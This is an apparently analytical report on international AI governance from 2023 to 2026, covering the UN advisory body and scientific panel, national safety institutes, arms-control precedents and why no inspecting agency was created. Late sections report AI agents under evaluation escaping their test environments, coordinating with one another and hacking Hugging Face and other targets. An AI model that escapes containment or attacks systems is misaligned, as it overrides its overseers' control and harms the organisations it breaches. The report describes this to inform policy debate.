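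Biden's October order went further. Its reporting rule was based on the Cold War-era Defense Production Act and also covered the results of developers' safety tests. But the American government had no duty to share the reports.

The chip controls were more important for relations with China. Washington had restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022, and Nvidia then designed slower versions that it could still sell in China. The new rules covered many of those too. In May, Altman had told senators that scarce chips gave the United States leverage to get other countries to accept common standards. The government instead used this leverage to hold back a rival. It could conceivably have offered China some access to chips in return for inspections, as the nuclear powers had offered technology to countries that accepted safeguards, but nothing suggests that it considered this in 2023.

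**China** answered a day later, when President Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure program. The initiative called for equal rights to develop AI and opposed attempts to cut off other countries' technology supplies. It also supported talks at the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but did not specify whether the institution would have any power over Chinese data centres. China eventually founded an international AI institution in Shanghai.

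The **United Kingdom** put most of its effort into the summit. In his September speech, Dowden said companies and countries were already in a "globally competitive race" and he did not believe anyone could "hold back the tide". He wanted governments to meet more than once a year and develop their own ability to test models. Britain had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce for this purpose, with Bengio among its advisers, and Dowden hoped it would become permanent and offer its work internationally. A national testing body needed no treaty, and it addressed Clark's complaint in July that governments lacked reliable ways to measure what AI systems could do.

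The **European Union** was already negotiating a law that the Commission had proposed in 2021. ChatGPT led lawmakers to add rules for general-purpose models. Under the December agreement, models trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of Biden's threshold, would face extra duties. The law would apply to foreign companies that sold their systems in Europe, so the EU could gain some influence over American developers without asking Washington to sign anything. France and Malta both pointed to this work in the Security Council.

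The **G7**, a group of seven rich democracies, had started its Hiroshima process in May under Japan's presidency. In October it published eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The code covered testing, incident reporting and security. The G7 governments agreed on a common text within six months, but China had no part in writing it and nobody was assigned to check compliance.

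A government could adopt every measure in the table without admitting a foreign inspector. Governments imposed the binding measures under legal authority they already had, while the measures that involved agreement among rival powers were voluntary. This approach made sense for a minister who had to show results by the end of 2023, but it also took up officials' time, and each new measure made it easier to say that the government was already dealing with AI.

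### What sponsors stood to gain or lose

The United States had the most to lose from inspections, because its companies had built most of the leading models and inspectors would have spent much of their time on them. In return, it could have gained a view into Chinese laboratories, but this was less certain because it depended on China's cooperation. In 2023 the United States could also expect to stay ahead by restricting chip exports to China, which seemed to offer some protection without a negotiation.

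A government that leads in a technology sometimes proposes international controls on it. The United States led in nuclear weapons when it proposed the Baruch Plan and what became the IAEA. A leader can offer others something they want and write the first draft of the rules. But Eisenhower already faced a Soviet bomb, and everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do. The Biden administration, by contrast, would have had to give up some of its advantage to deal with AI systems that nobody had built.

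Distrust between the United States and China would have made negotiation difficult even if both had wanted an agency. The American speaker in July, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said no country should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", while Zhang attacked technological hegemony. Neither named the other. Each government had reason to fear that the other would use an inspectorate to collect secrets, and a reporting system would have given both more information about where their rival's best chips were. Better wording cannot remove this objection, because providing such information is part of what a successful inspectorate does.

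The United States and China had not ruled out talking. Biden told the General Assembly that he would work with other leaders on AI, "including our competitors", and Britain invited China to its summit. Diplomats could have followed up by exploring an agreement on reporting large training runs, which would have been a much smaller request than the agency OpenAI had described.

Developing countries mostly had other priorities, such as access to the technology. Nigeria's communications minister, Olatunbosun Tijani, said in New York that the biggest question for his country was whether it would get to use AI to raise living standards at the same pace as the West. He thought that even the discussion of governance had "been led from the West", Peltz reported. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, wanted AI developers to take account of the languages and histories of countries that earlier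 technologies had left behind. Indonesia's foreign minister asked for access to safe digital technology.

An agency that only inspected frontier developers would have done little about these concerns. It might have protected Nigeria from a catastrophe, but Nigeria had no frontier laboratories to open to inspectors in return, and its government had more immediate problems. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, supported Guterres's efforts on AI but said that the climate crisis was taking up all the attention. To win votes at the UN, a sponsor would have had to add training, computing power or cheaper access to models. That would have increased the cost and made the agency more like the actual IAEA, which runs a large technical aid program alongside its inspections.

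These countries had good reason to complain about the existing forums. A UN report in 2024 found that 118 of the UN's 193 members took no part in any of the major AI governance initiatives, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. Seven countries, all developed, belonged to every one. Governments with little say in the G7 or similar groups might well have supported a universal agency for that reason alone, but they would have wanted votes in it. Governments already in the smaller groups could make progress there without sharing control.

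Companies also influenced governments, although the clearest evidence concerns binding laws, not an international agency. In June 2023 more than 150 executives signed an open letter warning that the AI Act would harm Europe's competitiveness. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most general models. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising developers, opposed heavy regulation. Lobbying changed the negotiations, but the final law still included binding duties.

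There was less reason to lobby against an international agency, because no government had proposed one. Publicly, the companies welcomed international discussion. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, told Peltz that the UN could "help harmonize all the conversations", and Google had helped build a website for the UN's own data. Clark went further, telling the Security Council that governments should not leave AI's development solely to private companies. The companies might have been less welcoming if a draft proposal had required unannounced inspections of their data centres.

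### Experts and the public

Public support could have made sponsorship more attractive, at least to governments worried about elections. But surveys from the period often covered AI regulation in general or national rules, so they are weak evidence of whether people would accept an international inspectorate.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey that asked 524 machine-learning researchers how much they trusted various organizations to shape AI in the public interest. They placed high trust in international organizations and scientific bodies, and much less in national militaries. This suggests that researchers would have been open to an international body. But researchers who trust the UN or a scientific society don't necessarily support inspectors, and the survey took place more than three years before ChatGPT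 made regulation a pressing issue.

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts whether they agreed with fifty statements about what leading AI laboratories should do. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports that 51 replied, and that 98 percent of them agreed that laboratories should have outsiders audit their models. The result shows strong expert support for one of the proposed agency's main functions. But the statement did not specify whether the auditor should be a private firm, a national regulator or an international organization, so a government could have met the demand with national rules.

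### Did anyone seriously ask?

A supporter of an agency could object that governments never turned the idea down, because nobody made them a proposal. OpenAI published a blog post, Guterres expressed his approval but left the matter to member states, and Britain asked the Security Council other questions. No foreign ministry received a draft statute to accept or reject. On this view, the silence in July reflects the lack of a campaign and is weak evidence of what governments would have agreed to.

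The usual reply is that any UN member could have circulated at least a short proposal for an agency without being invited to. Two middle-sized countries had recently done something similar. The United Arab Emirates reminded the Council that it and Switzerland had proposed a group on digital technology to Guterres five years earlier, which led to his High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation.

South Korea is a partial exception to that reply. It repeatedly proposed an organization and offered to host a forum to work on it. Digital Watch's *South Korean President calls for global digital ethics rules at UNGA 78* reports that it also planned to work closely with the UN's new advisory body. South Korea had some industrial influence, since its companies made much of the memory used in advanced AI chips. But it had no way to secure access to American or Chinese laboratories, and it did not publish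 draft articles that those governments would have had to respond to. Spain offered a building and some help but did not say who should found the agency.

The objection therefore has some force, but it explains less than it seems to. A serious attempt would have needed a government to choose a limited function, such as confidential reporting of the largest training runs, and ask Washington and Beijing for their terms. Nobody is known to have done this in 2023, so we can't be certain that the US and Chinese governments would have refused. The governments with the most influence over developers could have tried this but put their effort into other measures, which is good evidence that an agency was not a priority for them.

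Supporting Guterres's advisory body was much easier, because governments could do so without deciding whether there should be an agency, what it would inspect or who would pay for it. Digital Watch's *AI at UNGA78* lists Singapore, South Korea, Monaco, Slovenia and Spain among the body's backers that September.

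## Setting up an advisory body instead

Guterres could appoint advisers on his own authority, so this part of his plan did not have to wait for governments. He launched the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened. Over the next three years, the UN and the summits each produced several more bodies, nearly all of which can only assess and advise.

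### A mandate that mentioned an agency

The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* web page lists 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity for a year. James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalization and AI, co-chaired the body. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was a member, as were Bremmer, Crampton and Yi Zeng, who had all joined the debate earlier. Donors paid for a small secretariat.

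The terms of reference for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, annexed to its *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), required two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, would analyse options. The second, due by 31 August 2024, "may provide detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines" for a new international agency, so the members could design one but did not have to. They also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which an inspectorate would have had to limit.

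The UN AI Advisory Body (2023) released its interim report on 21 December. It proposed seven functions for international governance, from looking for emerging risks to holding parties to agreed norms, and described them as tasks for "a potential institution". Kaye (2024) noted in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that the members had produced the thirty-page report within two months of the body's formation.

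They then consulted more than 500 experts in 18 sessions on particular subjects and received comments from over 150 organizations. In May 2024 the UN technology envoy's office surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries. Of these, 71 percent were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months.

### What the final report said about an agency

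In their final report, published in September 2024, the members wrote that they "do not currently recommend establishing such an agency".

The members gave two reasons. The case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and member states had not shown much appetite for "an expensive new organization". The members also wrote that they had kept in mind what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, which suggests that the second reason weighed heavily.

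They supported the first mainly by explaining where the usual comparisons fail. They made the familiar point about private companies' role in AI, and also expected AI weapons to be cheaper and easier to hide than nuclear weapons. They thought CERN was a better model for sharing benefits, but that AI needed a more distributed approach than experimental physics.

The members also described when their answer might change. If the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", states might need to consider an institution with monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement powers. Possible thresholds included the following:

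- The prospect that someone would develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI.
- The deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state.
- Signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not think existing systems showed.

An agency founded in those circumstances could set safety standards, monitor systems that threatened international peace or human rights, investigate incidents, verify compliance, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. The members added that a future agreement might include pooled research modeled on CERN. Their list is broader than OpenAI's proposal because it includes emergencies and benefits for poorer countries.

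The thresholds are too vague to trigger anything. The signatories of the extinction statement feared uncontrollable AI in 2023, so a "prospect" of it could have existed then, and the report did not make anyone responsible for declaring that a threshold had been crossed. The members recognized part of the problem. They warned that states might respond too late if they waited for the threat to emerge, and suggested that a scientific panel commission research on the question as part of a "watching brief".

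Instead of an agency, they made seven recommendations. By late 2026 the UN had acted on most of them in some form.

| Recommendation, September 2024 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | At work since March 2026 |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Annual; first held in July 2026 |
| Exchange for AI standards | Standards bodies share a database |
| Network to build AI skills and capacity | 27 centres in five regions |
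| Global fund for AI | Proposed by Guterres |
| Global framework for AI data | UN working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Office for digital and emerging technologies in general |

WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports the number of centres and the proposal for a fund. Most of the seven were meant to share knowledge or help countries use AI, and none would have allowed laboratory inspections.

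### From the Global Digital Compact to the panel

On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to its Pact for the Future. The Compact includes commitments to set up a scientific panel and start a global dialogue on AI, as quoted in slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. It also asked the Secretary-General to take the proposed fund into account and to suggest how to set up an office, but it did not mention an agency.

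Governments then took eleven months to agree on the details. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which Rahimi-Midani (2025) called difficult in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*. On 26 August 2025, the Assembly adopted the result without a vote.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel forty members with three-year terms, at most two from any one country or employer. They may review existing research and must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs when they think these are necessary. They must disclose conflicts of interest. Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI.

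The dialogue lasts up to two days a year. Governments, companies and others discuss AI, and two co-chairs write a summary. The Advisory Body had recommended two meetings a year at which states could voluntarily report serious AI incidents, but the resolution does not mention incident reports. It also leaves out the proposal for the panel to study when the world might need an agency.

The resolution contains no budget figure. The UN Secretariat must support both bodies "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

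The United States let the resolution pass in 2025 but was one of two countries that voted against the list of forty members the following February. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the members came from more than 2,600 candidates and will serve until February 2029.

### What the panel and the dialogue have done

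The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, which is very fast by the IPCC's standards. The report's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, said members had included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

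The findings show that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, so inspectors with access to just those two countries could cover nine-tenths of it. But The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* adds that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Recruiting inspectors from many countries would therefore still be hard, three years after Hausenloy and Dennis worried about the small pool of candidates.

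In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.) The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident on 21 September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control such systems, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

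This comes close to the Advisory Body's first threshold, but it did not start any formal process towards an agency. Unlike an inspectorate, the panel could not demand OpenAI's records or question its staff. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had published its own investigation in August, but it too has no legal power to obtain evidence.

Ahmed (2026) has already challenged the panel's independence, alleging in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that it had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The charge comes from one news outlet's investigation. The UN's rules require members to disclose such interests but do not expressly exclude people who have them. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued more broadly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel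 Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels lose authority unless they are free enough from governments to be credible and governments also accept them.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. Organizations and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put building AI capacity first, while most others put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Only governments can create an agency, so a sponsor would have to offer them help building capacity as well as safety.

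The *EJIL: Talk!* article found that the statements contained very little about a forum that could keep AI from threatening peace or security. The EU and Australia stressed human rights, while the Group of 77 developing countries and China left them out. The common theme was access to the technology. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, said that same week that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". The UN's telecommunications agency also launched an AI commission whose members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but its job is to widen access and build trust, not to regulate.

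Guterres went further in November 2026, when he asked states at a summit in Barbados to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes a weaker appeal from the end of the same meeting, for states "to begin discussions". He did not say who would provide the oversight. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

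### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The summits began with fewer countries and a narrower subject. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ. The declaration has no legal force. A smaller group of governments and companies at the summit also backed government testing of new models before release. China signed the declaration but was not in that group.

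Britain then commissioned Bengio to chair an international scientific report on AI safety. Governments nominated advisers, while independent experts wrote the text and made no policy recommendations. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio now leads the report and the UN panel. The two overlap considerably, but the UN panel answers to every member state and covers many subjects besides safety, such as education and culture.

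The safety institutes have done more practical work. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These tests partly addressed Clark's complaint to the Security Council that governments could not measure what such systems could do. But the companies gave access voluntarily and could have released the models regardless of what the institutes found.

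An international network of institutes formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They planned to share research and run joint tests. China was not a member, so the network could not help the United States and China check on each other.

Safety has since become less prominent. In February 2025 the American and British governments declined to sign the declaration at the next major summit, in Paris. That month Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. With that instruction, it is unlikely to help arrange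 for foreign inspectors. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

### Who can inspect, audit, test or restrict

OpenAI's May 2023 post proposed an agency whose main functions would be to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set security levels. The table compares these functions with what the new bodies can do and with the strongest legal powers available elsewhere.

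| Function | UN panel and dialogue | Safety institutes | Strongest legal power elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | None | No general right of entry | The European Commission can demand information and access to models |
| Require audits | None | None | No international body; some national duties |
| Test | Review other people's tests | Yes, usually with the company's consent | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models |
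| Restrict deployment | None | None | The Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU |
| Set security levels | None | Advice | The AI Act requires adequate security for the largest models |

The European Commission comes closest to the agency OpenAI proposed. The AI Act gives it powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which were scheduled to begin in August 2026. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe. It might not cover a system that an American company is still evaluating internally, as in the Hugging Face incident, and it does not apply to a model that a Chinese company keeps in China.

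Audits still depend mostly on promises. In September 2026, President Trump convened several technology executives, who signed an accord. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation, and the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it provides for an external auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, no government can use it to force a company to accept an audit.

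No organization performs any of these functions worldwide with the power to compel compliance. Testing has made the most progress because a company can agree to it one model at a time and may learn something useful from the results. A company gains much less by giving an outsider the right to stop a release.

### Why these bodies passed

Cost is the simplest reason governments chose these bodies over an international agency. Donors funded the Advisory Body, the panel and dialogue rely mostly on existing staff and voluntary contributions, and each safety institute is part of a national budget. No government had to commit to annual payments to a new organization, as the IAEA's members do.

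The new bodies also impose no duties on states. A government can ignore the panel's report, stay silent at the dialogue or leave the network of institutes without breaking any law. China and the United States could both accept the August 2025 resolution because it did not require either to reveal anything about its computers. Excluding military AI removed another likely objection.

Setting up these bodies did not require new international law either. Guterres could appoint advisers, the UN General Assembly could create a panel by resolution, and ministers could set up testing teams within their own departments. An inspectorate would have needed a treaty that both leading AI powers were willing to ratify.

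A panel can also keep working despite opposition that would cripple an inspectorate. The United States voted against the panel's members, but they could still meet and publish because they mostly needed research that was already available. Inspectors who lost access to the United States would miss three-quarters of the computing power that the panel counted.

### A foundation or a substitute

The members of the Advisory Body believed that weak institutions could grow stronger, and they cited chemical weapons as an example. States adopted limited rules in 1899 and 1907, banned the weapons' use in 1925, and adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its inspectors, in 1993. The example supports them, but the process took 94 years and spanned two world wars. The IAEA grew faster, though its statute allowed inspections from the start.

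The new bodies have produced some of what an agency would need. The institutes have trained people to test models, and the panel gives governments a common account of the risks. The resolution requires the co-chairs of the second dialogue, in May 2027, to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Those understandings will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact. A government that wanted an agency could ask for one during these talks.

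The argument that these bodies replaced an agency is based on what happened to the mandate to study one. In October 2023 a UN body had permission to work out an agency's functions, form and timeline. Less than a year later it recommended a panel and a dialogue instead. Governments then removed incident reporting from the dialogue and gave nobody the task of studying an agency. The panel cannot easily take on that task because its annual report must not be prescriptive. Ministers asked about global oversight can also point to the panel, the dialogue and a network of institutes.

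These bodies took up the attention and diplomatic effort that a draft agency would have needed, but "replaced" is still too strong a word because no government had offered a draft. The foundation view is weak for a different reason. Testing skills and scientific reports do not lead to a right of entry unless governments grant one. The Compact's review is the next scheduled chance for governments to move in that direction, for instance by restoring incident reports or letting the panel ask companies for evidence. They could also use the review to let the panel and the dialogue end.

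## Testing the explanations for why no agency followed

Five explanations for why no agency was created come up repeatedly: nobody had a usable design, no major state wanted one, governments did not yet believe in the danger, the IAEA and CERN were the wrong models, and there was too little time to negotiate a treaty. All five were at least partly true in 2023, so we cannot identify the real reason from that year's evidence alone. The table lists what else we would expect to see if each explanation were the real reason.

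| Explanation | If it is true, we should see | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No usable design | Governments ask for drafts or object to particular gaps, and begin talks once good drafts exist | Governments refuse an agency in principle while drafts are available |
| No major state wanted it | States with leading developers refuse or stay silent, however good the design | A leading AI power sponsors an agency and it still fails |
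| Danger not believed | Support grows after visible harm, including in Washington and Beijing | Leaders accept the danger and still refuse |
| Wrong analogies | Proposals that drop the comparison do better | Such a proposal meets the same refusal |
| Too little time | Governments are drafting, but slowly | Nobody is drafting, or similar bodies have started within months |

The claim that no major state wanted an agency needs the most care, because it is circular if the only evidence for it is that no agency exists. Supporting it requires separate evidence of what a government wanted, such as a public refusal. The explanations can also be true together. If an agency needs a design, a sponsor and a believable danger, the lack of any one of them is enough to stop it.

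### Earlier cases

Governments have tried to control dangerous technologies and other cross-border threats before, with different mixtures of design and political will.

| Case | Design | Leading states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Detailed plan | Soviet Union refused | No authority |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Targets and trade rules | United States pushed for cuts | Binding limits, no inspectors |
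| IPCC, 1988 | Simple mandate | Willing | Panel, then a weak treaty in 1992 |
| Financial Action Task Force, 1989 | One paragraph, rules added later | G7 agreed | Country reviews without a treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | American draft from 1984 | Willing by about 1990 | Inspectorate |
| Verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, 2001 | Complete draft | United States refused | No protocol |

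The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can act before the science is settled. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. The United States was a major producer but wanted deep cuts, and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had accepted the idea of international limits in 1986. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

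This is weak evidence that a scare would be enough for AI, because CFCs were a small group of chemicals, companies expected to sell substitutes for them, and no army thought it would lose a war without them. The protocol also relies on countries to report their own figures, so it shows little about whether governments would accept inspectors.

Governments started with advice on climate change. Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and countries signed a climate convention in June 1992. An advisory body can evidently help to produce a treaty within four years. But the convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did, and the United States never ratified it. The case therefore supports the hope that a panel will lead to negotiations, but it doesn't show that governments will then accept control.

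The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example of a design that had to wait for willing governments. In April 1984 the United States presented a draft treaty with intrusive inspections at short notice. The Soviet Union resisted them until August 1987, when it accepted mandatory inspections of suspected sites, and in 1990 the two countries agreed to destroy most of their stocks. The convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost nine years after the American draft, and took effect in April 1997. The delay did not come from ignorance of the danger, since Iraq was using poison gas during the 1980s.

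Chemical companies helped with trial inspections, so commercial secrecy need not stop a treaty. But chemical weapons were relatively easy to give up because well-equipped armies could protect their soldiers against them. Frontier AI has been growing more valuable to both the United States and China.

Biology is a closer parallel to AI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and governments began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The chairman circulated a complete text in March 2001, but the United States rejected it that July, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats but would expose defence work and company secrets. Even after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States a few months later, the American delegation tried in December to end the negotiating group's mandate.

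A finished draft and a frightening attack were not enough in that case without American support. But the case doesn't clearly show whether the obstacle was political will or the protocol's design, because the technical objection had some merit. Vaccine laboratories and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment, just as developers can train a medical model and a cyberweapon on the same chips. The United States might have accepted a protocol that worked better, or it might have found another objection.

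The Financial Action Task Force is the best evidence against the time explanation. According to Trager's December 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments can therefore very quickly set up a body that reviews national laws. However, the G7 had unusual leverage because banks everywhere needed access to its members' financial systems. Nobody was asking those members to admit foreign inspectors, either.

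The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan may show why a major state might not want international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviewed, argue that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By contrast, they argue, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. If they are right, a government that expects to win the race will refuse controls, and its rival will suspect any controls that the leader proposes.

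### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon set out a theory of why timing matters in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he interviewed people in Washington about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. An accident may draw attention to a problem, specialists may have worked on a proposal for years, and an election may change what politicians will support. When the three come together, a policy window opens, a short period in which public attention makes a normally blocked policy possible. People with a proposal ready can then attach it to the problem before attention moves elsewhere.

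This explanation fits parts of 2023 well. ChatGPT and the extinction statement drew attention to a problem, but the proposals were only a few paragraphs long. South Korea repeatedly promoted a new organization but published no draft articles and had no way to bring in the United States or China. In March 2024, ten months after OpenAI's post, Klein and Patrick wrote in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that the search for a single institution had already faded. They blamed geopolitics and the variety of problems and participants, and expected treaties to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

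If Kingdon's theory applies, specialists should write the treaty before the crisis, though a ready proposal may still fail. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered plans for nuclear control that would normally have looked naive. That policy window lasted seven years, and the Acheson–Lilienthal report was far more detailed than anything available for AI in May 2023, but the authority it proposed was never created.

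Kingdon's theory is also harder to apply internationally, because he studied one national government, whereas an AI inspectorate would need favorable politics in Washington and Beijing at about the same time. The theory is better at explaining how an idea gets attention than whether a government will adopt it. It is also difficult to refute, because any failure can be blamed on a short window or unfavorable politics. It becomes more testable if we ask whether a better supply of proposals leads to negotiations the next time people are frightened.

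### The danger becomes visible in 2026

That next time came in the summer of 2026. According to Trager, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got out of their separate test environments, found one another and used a message board to plan the attack on Hugging Face. He writes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Tencent also discovered agents that had hacked their developers, other businesses or governments.

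The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. The Brussels Times reported that Altman and Elon Musk backed him, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta still wanted to press ahead.

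Amodei's later essay on the subject focused on principles for legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of its critics, argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to set a good example also draws other companies into the race to superintelligence. Governments may therefore be unsure how far to trust a company that asks for a slower pace while competing to build the best model.

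By the UN's count, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's opening week that September, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In 2023, just over twenty had discussed it. Raising concerns doesn't show what leaders would give up to reduce the danger, but it is hard to argue that governments hadn't heard about it.

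### Who asked for an institution, and who refused

This time some heads of government did ask for an institution, though cautiously. On 21 September, Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with leaders from eighteen other countries and the European Commission. They wanted mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed capability thresholds.

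This is much closer to an agency than what the fifteen Security Council members said in July 2023. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain, and by 20 November 32 states and the Commission supported the call. But agreeing to "explore" does not commit anyone to founding anything. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement does not specify the thresholds or create an agency or a mandatory global testing system. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea were missing at the launch. South Korea's absence is the oddest, given what its president had asked for in 2023.

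The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also said the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. Speaking to the Security Council on 23 September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body and asked governments to build their own expertise and share best practices.

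Altman and Amodei briefed the Council at that same meeting. Altman said laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that countries would have to cooperate. In 2023 he had named the IAEA as a precedent, but neither Arab News nor Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he repeated the request. Amodei was more specific, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. He suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and wanted systems that would let states assess frontier models and check each other's promises. He also asked for common tests and a way to notify other countries of serious incidents. Governments could do all of this with or without an agency.

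Clément Delangue of Hugging Face drew a different lesson from the attack on his company. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that his staff had defended themselves with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than American ones, and that he wanted more open-source AI. An agency that limited access to powerful models would have to answer the objection that its rules may hinder defenders as well as attackers.

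| Government or official | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Norway, Finland and other signatories | Explore an institution for standards and verification |
| United States | No global regulatory body |
| China | Stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation |
| United Kingdom | Make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 |
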